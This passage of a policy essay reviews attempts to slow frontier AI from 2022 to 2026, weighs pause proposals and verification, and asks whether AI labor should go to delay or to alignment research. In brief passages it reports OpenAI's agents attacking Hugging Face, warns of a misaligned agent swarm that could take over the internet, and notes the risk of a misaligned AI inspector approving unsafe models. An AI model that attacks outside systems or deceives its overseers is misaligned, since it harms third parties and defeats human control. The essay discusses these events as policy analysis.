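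She also thinks a pause would make alignment research worse, because researchers could only test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. Before GPT-3 they had no general-purpose models to study, and she considers much of their theoretical work from then useless or misleading. In 2023 she found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially better aligned. OpenAI's later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over its alignment failures suggests that alignment was further from solved than she believed, but it also supports her case against a pause, since researchers could hardly have studied those failures in GPT-4.

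Belrose's remaining objections are about evasion. She expects that a pause in some countries would drive work underground or abroad, often to less careful developers, and that companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. The chip export controls are a partial test, since they also restrict AI development in one place but not another. Chinese developers found several ways around them, which shortened the delay, but the controls still seem to have delayed those developers by a few months.

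Supporters of a pause mostly answered by proposing a better one. *Pause For Thought*, an essay surveying the debate, notes that the organizers could not find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause like the open letter's. It describes two main alternatives. In a "surgical" pause, the leading developers keep going until just before AI becomes dangerous, then stop for as long as their lead allows. If China were two years behind, the developers could stop for almost two years. However, they may not be able to tell when that moment has come or how large their lead is. In a "regulatory" pause, governments hold back frontier models until they have set up an agency to test and license them.

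David Manheim, who favored the regulatory version, pointed to the successful bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning, and argued that most treaties do some good even when compliance is imperfect. But the debate also persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had thought. A commenter on a repost of Belrose's essay thought the main question was whether other countries would join. Belrose would not be satisfied even if they did, because she fears that enforcing a global pause could lead to permanent tyranny. *Pause For Thought* dismisses this worry, arguing that when global treaties fail, it is usually because countries do not sign them or because the treaties are ineffective.

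Nobody imposed a general pause between 2022 and 2025, so these drawbacks hardly count against the efforts of those years. Belrose's argument is more relevant to proposals for a pause now, and overhang is a weaker objection to a late pause than to an early one.

### Publicity and political backlash

Warnings about powerful AI can also persuade people to build it. Musk's fear of what Google might do with DeepMind helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI led to the founding of Anthropic. The pause letter did not clearly have the same effect. Musk had already registered xAI's predecessor before the letter was published, and ChatGPT gave investors a stronger reason to pay attention to AI than a petition could.

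Governments may react similarly. Some critics expect that if safety advocates convince the US government that AI will decide the future, the government will develop AI for the military instead of stopping it. US policy did move in that direction in 2025, when the government gave OpenAI and Anthropic defense contracts worth up to $200 million each and Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. But rivalry with China and hopes of economic growth would probably have produced much of this anyway, and the contracts are tiny compared with private investment in AI.

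Political backlash can speed AI up by removing rules that would have slowed it down. When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, he removed little that would have slowed AI, because the order had set no limit on training. Backlash may do more harm later, if restraint on AI becomes a partisan issue and a government that needs to slow development can no longer get the votes.

### The net-delay table

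The table shows an estimate of how many months later (+) or earlier (−) late-2025 frontier AI arrived because of each effort or contribution. The middle column is a best guess, and the columns on either side are roughly the most pessimistic and optimistic values that seem defensible.

| Effort or contribution | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | Data on what developers did, judgment about OpenAI's plans |
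| Conditional-pause commitments | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | Data: no known pause before 2026 |
| Delayed releases | 0 | +0.5 | +2 | Judgment, based on Amodei's recollection |
| Agreements between developers | 0 | 0 | 0 | Data: no known agreement to slow down |
| Chip export controls | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | Data on who led, judgment about chip supply and shared methods |
| Publicity and political backlash | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | Judgment |
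| Subtotal for the slowing efforts | −2 | 0 | +3.5 | |
| Anthropic as a competitor, up to 2025 | −5 | −1 | 0 | Judgment |
| Research on human feedback | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | Judgment |
| Founding OpenAI and scaling up to GPT-3 | −12 | −4 | −1 | Judgment |
| Total | −21 | −5.5 | +2.5 | |

The estimate for OpenAI matters most. It assumes that safety advocates brought large language models forward by eight months, with a range of two months to two years, and that half of this speedup had disappeared by late 2025. If none of it had disappeared, the middle value would be −8 months. The middle value for Anthropic assumes that competition from Anthropic made the frontier advance 3% faster for three years, which adds up to about a month. The pessimistic value is the critic's guess from 2023.

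The pessimistic total is almost certainly too low. It combines the worst case for every row, and it counts some of the same acceleration twice, because ChatGPT's success depended on both RLHF and GPT-3. The large numbers are also all guesses, and the rows with the best data are all close to zero.

Whether the efforts to slow AI helped depends mainly on how much Anthropic delayed later models by keeping the first Claude private. In the middle column, that delay is half a month, which exactly offsets the time lost to publicity and backlash. If the delay was two months, the efforts gained six weeks overall, and if there was no delay, they lost two weeks.

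It takes much more to make the total positive. If OpenAI's early work was almost fully replaceable, the middle estimate rises from −5.5 to −2.5 months. If Anthropic's competition also made no difference, it rises to −1.5, and crediting the withholding of Claude with two full months brings it to zero. Someone who thinks safety advocates have bought time overall has to accept all three assumptions and at least one more, such as that research on human feedback brought nothing forward. A simpler way to get a better result is to leave out everything before 2022, on the grounds that the later campaigns did not cause it. The middle estimate is then −1 month, which is too uncertain to show whether the true total is above or below zero.

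## What the record implies for using AI labor to delay

The efforts of 2022 to 2025 failed mainly because few developers or governments wanted to slow down, and more AI labor would probably not have changed that. AI labor looks more useful when people already want a slowdown, since it could help them judge which models are dangerous and check that others are keeping to a deal. Most AI labor should probably still go to alignment research, but it seems worth using some to build the tools a slowdown would need.

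### The proposal

AI systems could do some of the work of slowing AI down, such as designing ways to monitor chips, testing models for dangerous abilities, looking for violations of an agreement, or drafting terms that rival governments might accept. In an earlier essay in his series on the alignment problem, Carlsmith lists AI labor that helps make a global pause possible as one "waystation", an intermediate goal that makes the rest of the path easier. He is more interested in using the same systems for alignment research instead.

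Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, divides the problem into three parts. Safety progress makes it possible to build more capable AI safely, risk evaluation shows which AI is safe to build, and capability restraint means not building the rest. AI labor could help with all three, but better safety methods are little use if developers won't pause, and a pause achieves nothing if nobody uses it to make safety progress.

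Using AI labor for alignment research requires less cooperation than using it to slow AI development. A developer can run AI alignment researchers on its own chips and apply whatever they find, but an agreement to slow down needs the consent of people who may not want one, however well an AI system drafts it. Carlsmith therefore calls restraint "an especially political problem", and thinks it is probably harder than alignment to make progress on with large amounts of automated labor.

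### Political will

The organisers of the 2023 pause letter had enough analysts. With more AI labor they might have defined "more powerful than GPT-4" properly or circulated a draft agreement with the letter, but neither would have given Altman a reason to stop training. Carlsmith has the same doubt about his own waystation. He writes that if governments could already impose a pause and mainly lack the will, it is not clear how much AI labor would help.

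He responds to this pessimism by arguing that political will may change for other reasons. As AI starts to transform the world, its power will get harder to deny, more people will feel its effects, and direct evidence of the dangers will accumulate. He also borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, two advocates of a global ban, to argue that very large efforts are possible once enough people see a threat. In the Second World War, the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars.

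The events of 2026 partly support him. Amodei says two things convinced him that AI companies must slow down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

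Employees added to the pressure. Joe Benton, who had just resigned from a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence" (Choe, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*). Altman said OpenAI would wait until 2027 to sell shares to the public while it focused on safety.

As far as anyone can tell, AI labor aimed at persuasion played no part in this change. People changed their minds because of what AI systems did and how fast they were improving. The change also has limits, since in November Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. AI systems could perhaps help by staging convincing demonstrations of risk before a real accident.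 But many people would have good reason to distrust an AI-written campaign about the dangers of AI.

### Rivalry and burning a lead

Rivalry can lead even worried developers to keep building. Carlsmith gives the example of two countries that could each build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the other country is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush too, since that lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and leaves you in charge if things go well. If it is going slowly, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, which is probably not worth it.

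This is a "stag hunt", named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. As in Grace's game from 2022, each side does best to cooperate if it expects the other to. AI labor could help by making it easier for each side to see what the other is doing. It would not help with a government that thinks the risk is negligible, because that government would rush whatever the others did. Several of the developers who rejected a pause in 2023 seem to have been closer to this position than to that of someone who would have paused if others had.

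A developer that is ahead can burn its lead without an agreement. It slows down by itself, uses the time for safety work, and speeds up again before rivals overtake it. The slowdown can last only as long as the lead. For a leading American company, that has usually meant a few months at most, and for the United States as a whole, about seven months over China. Carlsmith adds that everyone may race harder to get a lead they can burn later. A developer could also drop out of the race and publish safety research, but only the developers that stayed in would then be at the frontier.

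In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a researcher at the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If he is right about the time needed, slowing down until the lead is gone can only be a small part of the solution.

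AI labor may shorten leads. Suppose American developers are ahead by seven months of progress at the normal pace. If they stop and AI labor doubles Chinese developers' pace, the Chinese developers catch up in three and a half months. The American developers could use their own AI labor to extend their lead before stopping, but they would then reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

### Ambiguous thresholds

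AI labor could have done more about the problem of ambiguous thresholds in Anthropic's conditional-pause commitment. AI systems could have designed better tests and sped up the analysis of the company's large laboratory trial, though the volunteers' laboratory work would have taken just as long. It is less clear that an unambiguous result would have led to a pause, since Anthropic might have rewritten its policy sooner instead.

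METR's work at Anthropic is a good test of how much AI labor can do, because both organizations had plenty of it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks there and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

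METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

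People also disagree about whether AI has met the threshold of doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. More analysis may narrow such disagreements, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough. Outsiders cannot settle whether the threshold has been met while Anthropic withholds most of the best evidence.

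### Verification

Developers never agreed to slow down between 2022 and 2025, so there was no agreement to verify. The lack of good ways to check compliance may have discouraged them from seeking one, because few people bother to negotiate a deal they expect others to break. There is no public evidence that a specific plan failed for this reason.

Monitoring compute is mostly an engineering problem, so AI labor should help with it. Carlsmith mentions chips that report their location, limits on which chips can connect to each other, metering of how much AI systems run, and ways to prove what a training run did. Compute is promising to monitor because frontier models need huge data centers and chips from very few suppliers.

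Research on better methods is much harder to monitor than data center construction, since it needs less equipment and leaves few visible traces. The United States might be able to confirm that China was not building new data centers, but it could hardly rule out a secret research project using chips that had escaped monitoring. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program for years despite a treaty against it. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out such projects would be "extremely scary in itself". AI labor could make that surveillance cheaper, which would help verify a delay but could also bring the dangers that worry Carlsmith.

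A slowdown also needs some way to approve the next model when it is safe. A neutral regulator can review a company's secrets and keep them within one country, but this is much harder between rival countries. If American developers showed their methods to an international body with Chinese staff, their government would expect the methods to leak, and a leak would help any secret project and shorten how long a pause could last. An AI inspector might read everything and report only whether a model passed, but both governments would have to trust whoever built it. The inspector would also have to be safe, since a misaligned one might approve a misaligned model.

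The main step towards verification in 2026 required permission more than labor. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and the company has begun working with them. The White House has since recommended similar steps for the rest of the industry and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### How soon would a rival catch up?

Algorithmic progress limits how long a pause can last if it depends on controlling chips. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, so a rival with few chips can eventually match a leader that has stopped. If the compute needed halves every h months, and the rival has a share f of the leader's compute, then

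months to catch up = h × log₂(1/f).

Carlsmith uses a halving time of eight months for the compute needed to reach a given capability. A rival with 10% of the leader's compute needs methods ten times as efficient, which takes about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months. A rival with 1% needs about 6.6 halvings, or four and a half years.

The eight-month figure is a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which studied 231 models and gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The table shows how the answer changes with other estimates.

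| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Months for a rival with 10% | Months for a rival with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024, slow end | 1.8-fold | 47 | 93 |
| Epoch AI, 2024, central | 2.8-fold | 27 | 53 |
| *The Price of Progress*, 2025 | 3-fold | 25 | 50 |
| Amodei's guess, 2025 | 4-fold | 20 | 40 |
| Epoch AI's later survey, high figure | 10-fold | 12 | 24 |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | about 60-fold | 7 | 14 |

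No single figure has replaced the one from 2024. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers a threefold yearly gain from the falling price of using open models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's guess and notes how closely it agrees with the other two. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes its range of two to six times a year from a 2024 study.

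The highest figure in the table may be the most relevant to a paused leader. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the least compute used to reach each capability level fell. The result depends partly on how the researcher chose to weight each level, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also suggests that catch-up is fast. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, Moonshot, with about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute, should have needed more than two years to catch up with GPT-5, but it came close within six months.

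Followers can be this fast partly because they copy, through distillation and published methods. A leader that stopped training would be harder to catch than these figures imply if it also kept its best model private. If it kept selling access, rivals could still get much of what they needed from the model.

There are also reasons to expect slower progress during a pause. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes, replacing an older type of network with the transformer and finding a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as compute grows, so a rival with few chips would gain less than the average trend suggests. Carlsmith also expects methods to improve more slowly if a pause leaves researchers with less compute for experiments.

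Falling hardware prices shorten the leader's advantage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. Combined with a threefold annual gain from better methods, this cuts the wait for a rival with a fixed budget and a tenth of the leader's compute from 25 months to 20. In the paper's example, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. Inspectors would therefore have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, and any limit on training compute would have to tighten over time.

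If compute needs fall by a factor of three to ten each year, a leader could stop for one to two years before a rival with a tenth of its chips caught up. A rival with half the leader's compute would catch up once compute needs halved, and one with equal compute and similar methods would need no time. The calculation is therefore more useful for a broad agreement that leaves out a few small projects than for an American company worried about another American company.

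Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled compute could be reasonably confident of holding off the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he is much more doubtful about decades. That is a serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to use a pause to make human researchers more intelligent before anyone returns to alignment. Carlsmith expects most ways of doing this to take more than ten years.

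### What a month is worth when AI does the research

AI labor also changes how much a month of delay achieves. The best evidence on this is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which mainly used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

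*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

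The METR team also found nothing that would clearly stop the pace from rising further. Mowshowitz notes that the result surprised many people, including METR's own staff. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of researchers. Cotra works this out in three steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods as well as more compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast.
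2. Better methods take both labor and experiments, and experiments take compute. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to speed up by a factor of four to nine.
3. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so keeping up the new pace takes more labor over time. Her guess for today is about ten times.

She says the result is as if each researcher lived ten days for every day that passes outside. This is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

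If safety researchers got the same help, a month of delay would be worth much more than it was in 2023. Under Cotra's square-root rule, ten times the labor with the same compute for experiments gives about 3.2 times the output. But capabilities also advance twice as fast, so safety research gains on capabilities only if its output more than doubles, which takes more than four times the labor. The table shows this, with "old" meaning the pace before the acceleration.

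| Speed-up of safety labor | Safety research per month, in old months | Safety research per old month of capability progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 times | 2 | 1 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Safety research may well be below the break-even point. METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, while much of alignment research deals with questions where nobody agrees on what a good answer looks like. If safety research is below that point, safety falls further behind with every month of full-speed development.

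The faster pace makes delay more valuable even if safety researchers get no help from AI. Suppose dangerous capabilities are 24 months away at the old pace and 12 months away at double the pace. An extra month then adds a twelfth to the time available for safety research instead of a twenty-fourth. But a developer that stops for a month also falls further behind, because rivals working at double the pace make as much progress in that month as they used to make in two.

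The effect of a pause also depends on which activities stop. A developer that pauses training while AI systems continue to improve its methods will build up an overhang much faster than anyone could have in 2023.

Carlsmith's rough test is that extending a delay is worthwhile as long as each extra year lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. Waiting has a downside because safe superintelligence might prevent deaths and other catastrophes. He puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. He thinks the threshold should be easy to meet for at least the first few years. If AI labor speeds up alignment research, the risk should fall faster at first, but the easy gains may also run out sooner.

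### Delay or alignment research?

A developer has a limited number of chips, so AI labor used to buy time is not available for alignment. Suppose a developer expects dangerous capabilities in 12 months and moves a tenth of its AI safety labor from alignment to verification tools and policy work. If alignment output is proportional to labor, the developer does 90% as much each month and needs 13.3 months to do what it would have done in 12. The diverted labor then has to delay dangerous capabilities by about six weeks to break even. If output grows with the square root of labor, monthly output falls by only about 5%, and the delay needed is less than three weeks.

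Even that small delay exceeds the middle estimate for the pause letter, the conditional-pause commitments and the agreements between developers, which is zero for all three combined. A small chance of a large delay could still be enough. A one-in-ten chance of gaining a year is worth 1.2 months on average, slightly too little in the proportional case and nearly twice what is needed in the square-root case. Diverting some labor therefore makes sense if alignment research already has so much that more would add little. Diverting most of it would require a much better chance of success than the record suggests.

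Carlsmith argues that safety advocates should not work only on restraint, because technical work makes a difference in many plausible futures, with or without a slowdown. Lifland would put more weight on gaining time. He doubts that anyone is a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with the companies' plans to use AI for safety research, which he calls "nebulous". If a developer relies entirely on those plans and they fail, it will need more time but will not have tried to gain it.

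Better tests are the easiest choice because they help with both alignment research and delay. Alignment researchers can use a test that reliably detects deception to check whether their methods work, and a failed result gives a regulator grounds to hold back the model.

### Three readings of the record

Someone could reasonably conclude that delay has failed and that AI labor should go to alignment. Developers promised to pause and then withdrew their promises, governments chose competitiveness, and more analysis would hardly have changed either. The best support for this view would be a year like 2026 that brought no slowdown. If developers continued at full speed despite clear evidence of danger and workable ways to check on each other, there would be little point in building more tools for restraint. The case would also be stronger if AI systems solved alignment problems that human researchers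 had failed to solve, and if independent evaluators found that the solutions still worked on the next generation of models.

Delay may also have failed for lack of tools that AI could supply. This explanation fits the trouble with thresholds, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked specifically for tools. The strongest evidence would be a negotiation in which both sides accepted the terms, gave up because they could not check compliance, and came back when a better method existed. The public record from 2022 to 2025 contains no such case, though private company or government records might. This is therefore the weakest explanation of those years, but it could easily become true of the next few.

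It seems most plausible that three years of weak effort predict little about how a stronger one would fare. Nobody tried a binding limit on training. The pause letter was a request, the companies wrote their own conditions for pausing, and the export controls were never meant to slow American developers. Once models began to cause visible trouble, Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks and OpenAI paused some of its training twice. But this reading can excuse any failure, since advocates can always say the effort was too weak, and the efforts may have been weak for the same political reasons that would defeat stronger ones. A fair test would be a binding limit on several frontier developers at once. The earlier record would look like a poor guide if training slowed by months and unregulated rivals did not make up the difference, and a good one if the limit passed and the frontier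 still advanced on schedule.

The timing of work on verification tools matters as well as the amount. Political will can change within weeks, as it did in September 2026, but engineers need much longer to design monitoring for chips, test it against people trying to cheat, and install it in data centers. Verification tools would have done almost nothing for the 2023 pause letter, but if governments decide to slow down, they will have to rely on whatever tools already exist.
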